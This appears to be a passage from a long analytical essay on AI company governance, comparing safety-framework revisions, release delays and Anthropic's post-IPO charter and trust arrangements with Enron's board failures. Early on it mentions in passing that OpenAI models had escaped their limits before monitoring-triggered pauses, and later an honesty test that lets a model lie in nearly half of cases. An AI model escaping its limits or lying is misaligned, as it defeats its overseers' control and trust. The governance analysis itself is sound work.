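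These pauses are substantial evidence against the view that OpenAI always puts speed first. They delayed its work while it was competing with well-funded rivals, and the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Some of the new rules also put the burden of proof on those who want to proceed, as Thiokol's engineers thought it should be. If a monitor raises a top-priority alert and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that developers should have to document why a training run is safe before they continue it.

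But the August and September pauses came after models had already escaped their limits, so they are better evidence of how OpenAI responds to an incident than of how it responds to a tester's warning. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", which leaves it room to continue without one. A company preparing to sell shares also has an interest in looking careful after a public embarrassment. And pausing training is easier than refusing to release a finished product, because customers and investors are already waiting for the product.

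### Delays and restrictions elsewhere

OpenAI had delayed a finished product before. In July 2025 it postponed for the second time the release of its open-weight model, which anyone would be able to download and modify. Altman said the company needed more safety tests and did not know how long they would take, according to Somatirtha's *OpenAI Pulls Brakes on Open-Weight AI Model*. The caution made sense because a company cannot recall a model that people have copied to their own computers. OpenAI released the model about four weeks later.

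Anthropic restricted a release more severely in April 2026, giving Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so that they could fix security flaws before attackers had a model with similar hacking abilities. Later that year, both companies tightened controls as their models approached the highest risk levels for biology, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*.

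A company that delays a release because it is short of chips, or because its model scores badly against a competitor's, would rather say that it needs more safety tests. Outsiders can give that explanation more weight if the company names the danger and later publishes what it changed, as OpenAI did with Astra.

### Whether a board has ever blocked a release

No AI company's board appears to have publicly blocked a release. The closest known cases are two delays that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee formally requested, according to Zico Kolter. He described them as a witness in Musk's lawsuit, without which the public might never have learned of them.

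Boards have little reason to announce a veto. An announcement would reveal to competitors that the company had a powerful model with problems, and embarrass the executives who proposed the launch. A board can also have influence without voting. Suppose one company's safety committee questions managers for three weeks, and they withdraw a launch before the committee decides. At another company, the committee receives a two-page summary the afternoon before a launch and raises no objection. Neither company has announced a veto, so outsiders could not tell them apart.

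The silence is therefore weak evidence that boards are powerless. The evidence would be stronger if a company repeatedly reported that its models had crossed a danger threshold, released each one on schedule, and never mentioned a question from a director. The silence is also stronger evidence at a company such as Anthropic, where Stokel-Walker found no clear rule on who has the final say. If the launch process has no set point for board review, a director who wants to stop a launch has to learn of it in time and raise the matter unprompted.

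### Public signs of a rushed release

The delay between a model's release and the publication of its system card is the easiest sign to measure, since both dates are public. It is most useful when compared with the same company's earlier delays. If a developer published its last four cards on launch day and the fifth is six weeks late, the delay deserves an explanation, particularly if the fifth model is the most capable. Small updates make the comparison harder, because a company may reasonably cover several of them in one report.

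The length of testing is harder for outsiders to track. Companies sometimes state in system cards when outside testers received a model and whether it was the final version, but they don't do this consistently. If testing time falls from eight weeks to two, better software may have made the tests faster. The drop is more worrying if the company announced the launch date before testing began, or if the testers say they needed longer.

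Testers sometimes disclose that their evaluations were limited. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, noted in April 2025 that it had evaluated OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time and with only simple tools, and warned that its results might understate the model's abilities. An outside group that depends on a company for access has a reason not to complain, which makes such remarks credible but also means that a lack of complaints is not very reassuring.

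In November 2026 OpenAI began letting METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce work inside the company as assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out procedures for resolving disputes and publishing results. If these groups' reports appear on time and include findings that OpenAI disputes, outsiders will have a much better record than they have now of safety objections at OpenAI and decisions to override them. If OpenAI releases a major model before an assessor's report on it is published, outsiders will at least know which assessor to ask about it.

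## Exceptions to the rules and weaker safety policies

A tester who objects to a launch often relies on a rule, such as a policy requiring certain safeguards for models with certain abilities. If the rule would block the launch, management can rewrite it or grant a waiver, which formally allows an exception while leaving the rule in place. Either way, the launch then complies with company policy without anyone having to answer the objection.

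Enron's directors waived the company's conflict-of-interest code for the same executive three times between June 1999 and October 2000. The company went bankrupt fourteen months after the third waiver.

### The partnerships at Enron

Enron traded contracts for gas and electricity, and by 2001 it was the seventh-largest listed company in the US. *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, gives the fullest account of what Enron's directors knew. Enron needed large lines of credit to settle its trades each day, so it depended on a good credit rating. But its profits swung from quarter to quarter, and its power plants tied up money for years before they earned much. Enron wanted to sell stakes in such assets to raise cash without adding debt, but had trouble finding buyers.

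Andrew Fastow, Enron's chief financial officer, offered to run private investment partnerships, known as LJM, that would buy assets from Enron and take on some of its risks. Enron's code of conduct barred officers from profiting from a business that traded with the company unless the chief executive decided the arrangement would do no harm. Fastow's plan was the kind of deal the code was meant to prevent, because he knew what Enron's assets were worth and would share the gain if Enron sold one to LJM too cheaply.

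The chief executive, Kenneth Lay, approved the plan and asked the board to ratify his decision, although the code did not require ratification. Emails from a later trial suggest that Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had insisted on this step. An Andersen accountant had written that the plan involved "conflicts galore" and wondered why any director in their right mind would approve it.

The directors approved it on 28 June 1999, in a one-hour conference call that also covered a stock split, a new corporate jet and a power plant in the Middle East. They had received the papers by fax three days earlier, and the board's finance committee had not reviewed them. In October 1999 the board approved a second partnership, LJM2, after a 90-minute meeting of the finance committee. The bank Merrill Lynch released its sales document for LJM2 the next day, so Fastow had evidently not expected a refusal.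 A year later the board approved LJM3 with even less debate, although it never became active.

The most damaging deals were four transactions called the Raptors, which began in 2000. For each one, Enron set up a new company and LJM2 put in $30 million. That outside money let Enron treat the new company as separate in its accounts. Enron then supplied its own shares, or contracts to buy shares, and within six months LJM2 had its $30 million back plus about $10 million in profit. Most of what remained in the new company was a claim on Enron's own stock.

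If Enron's shares in a technology firm fell in value from $100 million to $60 million, it would normally have reported a $40 million loss. The Raptor company had promised to cover such losses, so Enron reported none. But the Raptor company could pay only with Enron's stock, so Enron was in effect insuring itself. According to notes from the meeting where the finance committee considered the first Raptor, it "does not transfer economic risk".

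In about a year, Enron used the Raptors to keep almost $1 billion of losses out of its results. The scheme could work only while Enron's share price held up, and in 2001 both the share price and the value of the investments fell. Enron ended the Raptors that autumn, took a charge of $710 million and cut its reported shareholder equity by $1.2 billion, partly to correct an accounting error. It also paid LJM2 $35 million to close out the deals. Investors sold, the credit rating collapsed, and Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December.

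### Safeguards that nobody checked

The board attached more safeguards to each new partnership. The papers for the first listed none. For LJM2, the chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, was to approve every deal. The finance committee added approval by the chief risk officer, Richard Buy, and a yearly review by the audit committee. By the time of LJM3, the safeguards also included approval by Enron's president, Jeffrey Skilling, a quarterly review by the finance committee and a check on Fastow's earnings from the partnerships.

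Almost none of these controls worked. Skilling later testified that he had not been required to approve the deals. Causey and Buy looked at procedure and risk, but neither checked whether a deal was fair to Enron. In at least 13 deals, the negotiators on both sides reported to Fastow. Enron completed some deals before the paperwork was finished, and others without the required signatures.

The audit committee could have discovered the missing signatures by asking for the approval forms, which were usually a few pages long, but its members never asked for one. At the first yearly review they received a single sheet describing eight deals in ten words or fewer each, and spent 15 to 30 minutes on it. The finance committee held one of its quarterly reviews and then stopped. Its chair, Herbert Winokur, received no report for the next meeting and assumed there had been no deals.

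Charles LeMaistre, chair of the compensation committee, had the job of finding out what Fastow earned. He twice asked Enron's head of pay for the outside income of all top officers, without naming Fastow, because he did not want to start gossip. She did not provide it, and he let the matter drop. A year later, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported on the partnerships, he and another director telephoned Fastow, who said he had made $45 million on an investment of $5 million. LeMaistre wrote "incredible" in the margin of his notes. Enron put Fastow on leave the next day.

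### What the auditor told the directors

Andersen had warned Enron's audit committee before the first waiver. At a meeting in London in February 1999, Andersen partners handed out a one-page table that rated several of Enron's accounting practices as high-risk. David Duncan, who led the audit, had written in his speaking notes that many of the practices "push limits". The committee did not receive the notes, but a lawyer for another partner at the meeting later confirmed that Andersen had told the committee this. No director objected or asked for a second opinion. Andersen gave similar briefings once or twice a year until 2001.

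Robert Jaedicke, a former accounting professor who chaired the committee, did not remember the phrase. He testified that when the directors met the auditors without management, the auditors usually said they were comfortable. The two accounts are compatible. Andersen rated the practices as risky but still approved them and gave Enron a clean audit opinion every year, so a director could easily have missed the warning.

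Andersen was more candid in private. It put Enron in its highest risk category in 1999 and 2000. In February 2001, fourteen of its senior partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client, and decided to do so. The next month, at Enron's request, Andersen took Carl Bass, a partner with oversight duties for Enron, off the account. Enron's directors said they had known none of this.

The subcommittee's staff drew up a chart of more than a dozen warnings that had reached the board. The report describes most of them:

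| Date | What the directors knew |
|---|---|
| February 1999 | The auditor rated several accounting practices as high-risk |
| June 1999 to October 2000 | Management asked for three waivers for Fastow |
| September 1999 | Enron was moving an affiliate, Whitewing, off its books while backing $1.4 billion of its debt with Enron stock |
| May 2000 | The partnerships had produced over $2 billion in cash flow for Enron in six months |
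| During 2000 | Management sought approval for Raptor deals three times |
| October 2000 | Affiliates outside Enron's accounts held $27 billion of its $60 billion in assets |
| End of 2000 | Revenue had risen from $40 billion to $100 billion in a year |
| March 2001 | *Fortune* magazine questioned Enron's opaque accounts |
| April 2001 | 64% of Enron's investments were "troubled" or below expectations |
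| Summer 2001 | Enron's books overvalued its international assets by $2.3 billion |
| July and August 2001 | Fastow sold his stake in the partnerships, and Skilling, by then chief executive, resigned |
| October 2001 | An employee had written an anonymous warning, and Enron would take a charge of about $800 million |

Some of these signs look worse in hindsight, since chief executives resign for many reasons and most boards would be delighted by rising revenue. The failure to question the May 2000 figure is harder to excuse. Fastow told the finance committee that month that he spent three hours a week on the partnerships, and nobody asked how he could produce $2 billion in half a year with so little effort.

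### Money that discouraged questions

Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, $27 million for consulting and $25 million for the audit. Andersen had also advised on the design of the partnerships and the Raptors, so its auditors were checking their own firm's work. Rejecting the Raptors would have meant telling a client that Andersen had sold it bad advice. Jaedicke considered Andersen's dual role an advantage because the auditors understood the deals from the start. That is a reasonable point, but it doesn't address the auditors' incentive to approve the deals.

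Each Enron director received cash and stock worth about $350,000 in 2000, more than twice the average at large US companies. Several had other financial ties to the company. John Urquhart received $493,914 for consulting that year, and John Wakeham, a member of the audit committee, received $72,000. Enron and Lay had given nearly $600,000 in five years to a cancer centre that LeMaistre and another director had led at different times.

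None of these payments shows that a director sold a vote, and the smaller ones are weak evidence of anything. Wakeham himself told investigators he had worried that Andersen was too close to management. The ties matter more as a group, because they affected a majority of the outside directors. The directors could recall only two occasions in many years when anyone voted against a proposal.

### The letter and the footnote

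Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice-president, wrote to Lay on 15 August 2001, the day after Skilling resigned. She said she was "incredibly nervous" that Enron would collapse in accounting scandals, and she singled out the Raptors. She wrote that many clever people had approved the accounting, but that their approval would not protect Enron if the public understood the deals.

Lay passed her concerns to Vinson & Elkins, Enron's main outside law firm, which had advised on the partnerships. In October the firm told the directors that an anonymous employee had raised concerns and that a preliminary inquiry had found nothing worth pursuing. The directors said nobody mentioned the Raptors to them. None of them asked to see the letter or asked who had written it.

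Watkins also complained that the notes to Enron's accounts did not explain the deals. The note on related parties in the accounts for 2000 was about a page long. It disclosed that a senior Enron officer ran partnerships that did business with the company and described some of the transactions, but did not make clear how much Enron stood to lose. The subcommittee called it "nearly unintelligible". In November 2001, after the press had exposed the partnerships, Enron covered the same subject in nine fairly readable pages.

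Enron's own board commissioned an investigation under William Powers, a law school dean, which concluded that the note was deliberately short. CNN/Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002) quotes the investigation's finding that management had put "considerable time and effort" into telling shareholders as little as possible about the partnerships. Still, a careful reader could have learned in early 2001 that Enron had made an exception to let a senior officer trade with the company for his own profit, though not what the exception cost.

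### The directors' defence

Five directors answered the criticism under oath at a hearing in May 2002. The hearing record has the same title as the later report, *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002). John Duncan, who had chaired the executive committee, said the board had worked hard and asked searching questions, but managers and auditors had hidden what they knew. As an example of the board's independence, he said it had declined in September 2001 to spend more than $300 million on two paper mills. Winokur said directors work part-time and cannot be blamed for problems others conceal from them.

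They had a good deal of evidence on their side. Nobody had told them that other employees had invested in the partnerships, including two who each turned $5,800 into $1 million. They said they had known of only three Raptors and had not been told about the quick payments to LJM2. Fastow, one of the people they relied on, later pleaded guilty to conspiracy.

But the directors could see the conflict of interest without this information, because management had openly asked them to permit it. They also missed some facts in their own papers. In February 2001, two committees received a list of deals that included "Raptors I, II, III, IV", and no one asked about the fourth. The lies help explain how the losses grew so large, but not why the board agreed to the arrangement.

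Winokur also argued that the board had applied the code rather than waived it, because the code let the chief executive permit an outside interest that would not harm the company. The subcommittee replied that the papers for all three partnerships contained explicit requests for a waiver. Even if Winokur was right about the wording, an exception can do just as much damage when the rules allow it.

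### How an exception becomes routine

Enron kept its ethics code throughout. The July 2000 edition, issued between the second waiver and the third, still contained the ban on private gain. Anyone who compared Enron's written ethics rules with those of a well-run company would have found little wrong.

Each approval also made the next one easier. Some directors said they had seen the first partnership as a one-time deal to protect the value of one stock, but management then presented LJM2 as a "follow-on." By the time management proposed LJM3, citing the gains from the first two, the partnerships had done more than twenty deals with Enron. A director who wanted to refuse would have had to explain what was wrong with an arrangement the board had already approved twice.

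The safeguards probably contributed to this. Each proposal came with a longer list of checks, which made it look safer than the last, though nobody had found out whether the earlier checks were working. The reports of good results came from the people who ran the partnerships. Fastow's team told the finance committee in May 2000 to expect a return of about 18%, and that October told LJM's own investors that the return had been 69%.

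Some waivers are reasonable. A company might let an engineer keep a small stake in a supplier she founded, or let a laboratory skip a test while a machine is being repaired. Such exceptions are narrow and end on a known date, and someone independent can check them. Enron's waivers went to one powerful executive, covered more and more business and had no end date. An outsider who learns of a second waiver for the same person should ask who examined the results of the first. US law now requires listed companies to disclose waivers for their top executives, which makes it easier for outsiders to ask this.

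### Safety frameworks that companies can rewrite

AI companies write most of their own rules on catastrophic risk. Their safety frameworks set out which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. A company that finds its framework inconvenient can publish a new version instead of seeking a waiver. It then complies with the new version, so an outsider who checks only for compliance will find nothing wrong.

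Some revision is healthy, because companies wrote the first frameworks in 2023 with little experience of testing for these dangers and were bound to get things wrong. The table classifies the main changes since then by their effect on what the company must do.

| Company and date | Change | Effect | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Recommended a level of security for each danger threshold | Clearer | Some abilities need stronger protection against theft |
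| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Stated that its adoption of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones | Looser | One company's safeguards achieve little alone |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Cut four risk levels to two, "high" and "critical" | Clearer | Only these two levels require action |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk | Removed | Usage rules and monitoring suit it better |
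| OpenAI, April 2025 | Allowed weaker safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones | Looser | Its own safeguards would then prevent less harm |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the thieves its security standard must stop | Looser | The standard was meant for less capable attackers |
| xAI, August 2025 | Replaced a draft with a full policy and numerical limits | Stricter | It had promised to finalise the draft |
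| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Added a threshold for harmful manipulation and reviews of some large internal uses | Stricter | Research had identified further risks |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Dropped its general pledge not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Removed | A careful company that stops alone may not make the world safer |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Promised regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases | Stricter | More transparency and accountability |

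Three of these six revisions made one part of a policy clearer or stricter and weakened another, so a headline that a company has "weakened" or "strengthened" its framework may leave out part of the change.

### Anthropic's abandoned pledge

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first policy of its kind from any company. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless Anthropic's safeguards kept the risk acceptable. However, since 2024 a footnote had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent protection.

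Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, restructures the policy by separating the company's recommendations for the whole industry from its own plans and moving its commitments related to competitors to an appendix. The company's plans consist mainly of a roadmap of safety goals and a series of reports on the risks of its models. Anthropic can miss a goal on the roadmap without having to stop anything.

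Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to keep what had worked, fix what had not and make its decisions more transparent. It also argued that if the most careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. This argument is serious because a pause by one company might delay a dangerous technology by only a few months, and the company would lose influence over how others built it.

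But the old pledge had another purpose. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped develop the idea of such policies with METR, describes them as a way to force developers to work urgently on safeguards. If a company may not train its next model until its security improves, everyone who wants the model has a reason to help the security team. Without that rule, the security team has to compete for staff and money like any other department.

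*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by researchers at the AI policy institute GovAI, cautiously sides with Anthropic. The researchers thought it better for a company to be honest about its limits than to keep commitments it would not follow in practice. Enron's history supports this view, because the company's code remained strict on paper while the board made exceptions to it. The researchers also valued the new reports, though they noted that these still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. They worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

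Anthropic has continued to revise the text. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect in April and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) in July, with the same main sections as in February. Frequent changes make a policy harder to follow, but Anthropic lists its revisions in a changelog, so outsiders can compare versions.

### Rules that depend on competitors

OpenAI's clause about rivals sets conditions for lowering a safeguard. OpenAI must first confirm that another developer has released a highly capable system without comparable protection. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

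If a rival released a model with no filter that helped amateurs grow a dangerous virus, people who wanted such help could already get it, so OpenAI's filter would prevent less harm. OpenAI could then replace a strict filter with a weaker one and still be more careful than the rival. Another developer could then do the same. Each company would be keeping its promise to do better than the worst developer, but the public would have less protection than before.

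At Enron, one approval by the board helped to justify the next, but an AI company can also use a competitor's decision as precedent. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all tied some of their safeguards to what others do, so each can cite the other two to justify lowering its own. OpenAI's promise to announce any adjustment helps protect against this, because its board, its staff and the public would at least know that it had lowered its safeguards and could dispute the reason.

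A company can also get around its framework by the way it interprets the rules. In its reply to the Midas Project about GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said that an ambiguous rule was narrower than it looked. Winokur made a similar argument about Enron's code. OpenAI may well be right about what it meant, and ambiguous rules are common in new policies. The best evidence of good faith would be for OpenAI to publish a clarification before the next model to which the rule might apply.

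OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, and five months later Google DeepMind added a threshold to its own framework for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. The two companies may simply disagree about the danger. OpenAI still has rules against political manipulation, but they govern how customers may use a model, not whether OpenAI may release it.

xAI's failing was lateness. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it promised to publish a framework by the following February. It met the deadline with a draft that applied only to future models, said it would publish a revised version within three months, and took about six. In the meantime it released Grok 4. The final policy had numerical limits, which many frameworks lack. For example, xAI aimed for its models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons. Another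 target was much less demanding: a model could lie in almost half of the cases in a test of honesty and still pass. xAI had no earlier policy to weaken, so the missed deadline is evidence about how seriously it took its promise, not about hollowing out.

### Learning or retreat

Companies say that nearly every revision reflects something they learned. Outsiders can help judge that claim by checking when the company made the change, who approved it, and whether the company replaced the safeguard it removed.

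A change is easiest to trust when no model is close to the threshold it affects. Anthropic's revision of May 2025 does badly by that test. The company excluded sophisticated insiders from its security standard on 14 May, then applied the standard to a model for the first time on 22 May, when it released Claude Opus 4. The timing may have an innocent explanation, because engineers often discover what is wrong with a rule only when they have to meet it. Protecting a model from a trusted employee who works on it every day is also much harder than keeping out ordinary criminals. But the change did not make employees any less able to steal the model, and Anthropic could have kept the rule and admitted that it did not yet comply.

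Board approval is less reassuring than it sounds, since Enron's board approved all three waivers. It helps if the people who approve a change gain nothing from it and have their own source of information. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the board to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no shares. At OpenAI, company leaders decide on changes to the framework, overseen by the board's safety committee. Anthropic's procedure gave people outside management a more direct role, although the trustees could only advise.

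A substitute safeguard has to address the same danger as the one it replaces. OpenAI gave up very little when it dropped its two lowest risk levels, because models at those levels had not needed special safeguards. Anthropic gave up more in February 2026, when it adopted risk reports in place of a pledge that could stop it from training a dangerous model. The reports can only inform the public of the danger.

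Two months later, Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview. The timing supports both readings of the February change, because Anthropic gave up its pledge shortly before it had a model it considered too dangerous for general release, but then held the model back anyway. It would be a harder test if a risk report described a serious danger in a model that a competitor was about to match. The new policy would have had the same effect as the old one if Anthropic delayed that model until its safeguards were ready, but critics of the February change would have been right if it released the model on schedule and cited the competitor.

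## Changes to charters, bylaws and voting control

Anthropic could drop its pledge not to train dangerous models by publishing a new policy. Changing who controls the company is harder, because the main rules on control are in its charter. Under Delaware law, a charter amendment normally needs a board resolution and then a majority of shareholder votes. Companies therefore change their charters less often than their policies, and charter changes last longer.

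### The clauses that decide a conflict

Suppose the chief executive wants to release a model and a group of directors wants to stop it. Most of the charter and bylaws has no bearing on who wins. The clauses that matter cover who elects and removes directors, what happens if the board ties, which votes can amend the charter, and what purpose the directors must serve. A few words in any of them can move control from one group to another:

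| Rule before the change | Rule after the change | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| A trust may remove a director for any reason | It may remove a director only for misconduct | The sitting directors |
| A trust fills four seats | It fills four seats, one of them with management's consent | Management |
| A tied vote fails | The chief executive breaks ties | The chief executive |
| Half the votes plus one can amend the charter | Amendments need two-thirds of the votes | Anyone with more than a third |
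| Directors must put safety before profit | Directors must balance safety and profit | Directors who want to accept a risk |

The company would keep the same board, trust and committees after each of these changes, so its organisation chart would look the same. Shares with extra votes can also make the other clauses almost irrelevant, as Elizabeth Holmes's shares did at Theranos.

The best way to judge an amendment is to work out who would win the same realistic dispute under the old text and the new one. Anthropic's listing is a good case to try this on, because the company replaced its charter but kept all of its governing bodies.

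### Anthropic's board, seat by seat

The listing closed on 20 November 2026. According to Anthropic (2026), the offering covered 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. Large technology companies bought more shares privately at the same time, and *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) put the total raised at nearly $120 billion.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust had gained the right to elect four of the seven directors only that February. All four of its seats were filled for less than seven weeks, from 14 April, when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, joined the board, until Jay Kreps, another of the trust's directors, resigned in May. loops presumed that Kreps had a conflict of interest and urged the trust to fill his seat, which was still empty in October.

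| Seats | Who filled them before the listing | Who fills them now |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Holders of common shares, who elected Dario and Daniela Amodei | Shareholders in a general vote, of which the founders have 50.1% |
| One | Investors with preferred shares, who elected Yasmin Razavi | Shareholders in the same general vote |
| Three | The trust, which elected Narasimhan, Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell | The trust |
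| One | The trust, but vacant since May | The trust, with the consent of the board's nominating committee |

The change in the last row matters most for safety. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, explains that the trust nominates the seventh director but cannot appoint or remove that person without the nominating committee's agreement. The founders will probably control the committee.

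A reader of the prospectus could easily miss the condition on the seventh seat. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that the trust's directors are a majority of the board and that the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" them. The word "generally" is needed because of the seventh seat. The condition remained after the October draft, since Zinner found an extra approval requirement for one of the trust's four seats in the final prospectus.

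Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to choose a company's board candidates. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is exempt because the trust's hold on the board makes it a "controlled company", and that it has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the nominating committee. The trust's majority therefore legally allows a founder to sit on the committee that may refuse the trust's candidate.

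### One dispute under both charters

Suppose a new Anthropic model turns out to be good at planning attacks on power grids. Management has built a filter and wants to release the model in two weeks, but the trustees think the filter needs three months of testing.

The trustees can't order a delay themselves under either charter. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the prospectus gives them no authority over daily management or strategy, so their influence comes from giving advice and choosing directors.

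Under the old charter, with every seat filled, the trust's four directors could outvote the other three and delay the release. If one of the four sided with management, the release would go ahead by four votes to three. The trust could then remove that director, elect someone else and have the board vote again. The second vote might come too late to delay this model, but directors who knew the trustees could remove them would have a reason to take the trustees' concerns seriously.

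Under the new charter, three directors answer to the trust alone and three are elected by a vote that the founders control, so the seventh director may decide whether to delay the release. The trustees still get their way if that director votes for the delay, but if the director votes for the release, the trustees need the committee's consent to replace them. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that trustees who disagree with the directors would have to remove them, and "may not be able to remove a majority".

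The difference is greater when the seventh seat is empty. While Kreps's seat was vacant, the chief executive could break a tie if he had no conflict of interest, but the trust could elect a fourth director whenever it chose and end that power. Now the committee can keep rejecting candidates, and while the seat is empty the trust's directors make up only half the board. A motion to delay a release fails on a tied vote, so management would not need a casting vote to block it.

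The founders have gained the power to refuse a seventh director, but not to choose one. If the two sides never agree, the seat stays empty, and that deadlock favours the people who run the company from day to day.

Real boards seldom vote in such neat blocs. Directors have a legal duty to the company, whoever elected them, and Dario Amodei might well support a delay, since he has publicly called for the whole industry to slow down. The exercise shows who would win a serious disagreement, but not how likely one is.

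### The founders' share and the employees' shares

Anthropic now has five classes of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and others | 49.9% of the general vote between them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The trust | Elects the trust's directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
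| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |

The single Class F share gives the founders far more votes than their stock would. Lichtenberg reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares. Together, the founders own about a tenth of the company. Anthropic can issue any number of new shares without diluting the Class F share's 50.1% of the vote, and a founder who gave away 98% of their stock would keep the same say over those votes.

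The founders decide by majority how to cast the Class F vote, so any four of the seven can control it. If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes follow those of the Class A holders. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. In theory, if only three founders were left, two who agreed could control the general vote. Six founders could also split evenly, which would leave the decision to public investors.

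In August 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes. In September, the company asked its shareholders to approve the extra votes, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

Extra votes for founders are so common that they are only weak evidence of bad governance. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic also spreads the votes more widely than some of its rivals. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* contrasts Anthropic's group of seven with SpaceX, where Elon Musk holds the power.

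The employees' Class E shares carry votes on specified protections in the charter, so the founders can't rewrite those parts with their 50.1% alone. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

When Anthropic first described the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong. If Mowshowitz is right, the coalition that can do this now consists of Anthropic's founders and employees.

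The value of the employees' vote as a safeguard depends on whose side they take. Staff at AI companies have resigned over safety, and some would surely vote against a plan to abolish the trust. But when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, almost all the staff threatened to leave unless he returned. Employees who own stock also have money at stake in a dispute over a delayed product, and management decides whom to hire and promote. Employees are more likely to restrain founders who want to sell the company to a careless buyer than founders who want to release a model that the staff have spent a year building.

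### Protection from investors and from the trust

Anthropic argues that the new charter protects the company's mission from financial pressure. According to KSL, the prospectus calls the co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". As an example of such pressure, Gadinis told Ortutay that Twitter's directors could hardly refuse Musk's offer in 2022, even if they thought he was the wrong owner, because it was so far above their advisers' valuation of the company. Anthropic's directors are allowed to weigh the public interest against such an offer, and no bidder can outvote the founders.

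Anthropic has committed to spending about $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing, with about $70.7 billion due within a year of September 2026. An investor worried about that money might want fewer delays and faster releases, but Anthropic has left such an investor almost no formal means of getting them. Class A holders can't win a general vote if the founders vote together against them, and Amazon and Google, with 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock after the offering, hold non-voting shares.

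Suppliers can also apply pressure in other ways. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. A model held back for three months earns no revenue in that time. Zinner cautions that these rights do not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

This defence explains the founders' 50.1% and the loss of the investors' seat, but not the consent rule for the seventh seat, which protects the founders from the trust. The trustees own no stock, and Anthropic (2026) describes them as independent of both management and investors. Anthropic could have shielded itself from Wall Street and left all four of the trust's seats alone.

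There may also be a good reason for the consent rule. The trust is a small body that answers to almost nobody. Its members choose new ones by majority vote and only have to notify the nominating committee in advance. One of the five seats was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus, so three people could have formed a majority. Without the consent rule, future trustees who had poor judgement or came under a government's influence could more easily take over one of the most powerful AI companies in the world by electing four directors.

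It also makes it harder for good trustees to do the job Anthropic created the trust to do. The founders have a financial interest that the trustees lack. At the offering price, 240 million shares were worth about $20 billion. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their stock, but that would still leave them about $4 billion apiece. One can believe they are sincere and still think that people with this much money at stake should not have a veto over who oversees them.

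On balance, the listing weakened the trust. The trust was meant to be able to replace a majority of the board if the company strayed, and it can no longer do that alone. The loss is limited, because the trust still fills three seats freely and can keep anyone it distrusts out of the fourth. The change fits the pattern of hollowing out, because the trust kept its name, its single share and its nominal four seats while losing some of its power. Anthropic disclosed the new rule before it sold shares to the public, which counts in its favour, but few people who read that the trust elects a majority of the board will know about the condition.

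How the seventh seat is filled will show whether the rule matters in practice. If the committee accepts the trust's first or second choice within a few months, and the new director sometimes votes against management, the rule will have made little difference. If the seat stays empty for a year, or goes to someone with close ties to the founders, the trust's majority will be only formal.

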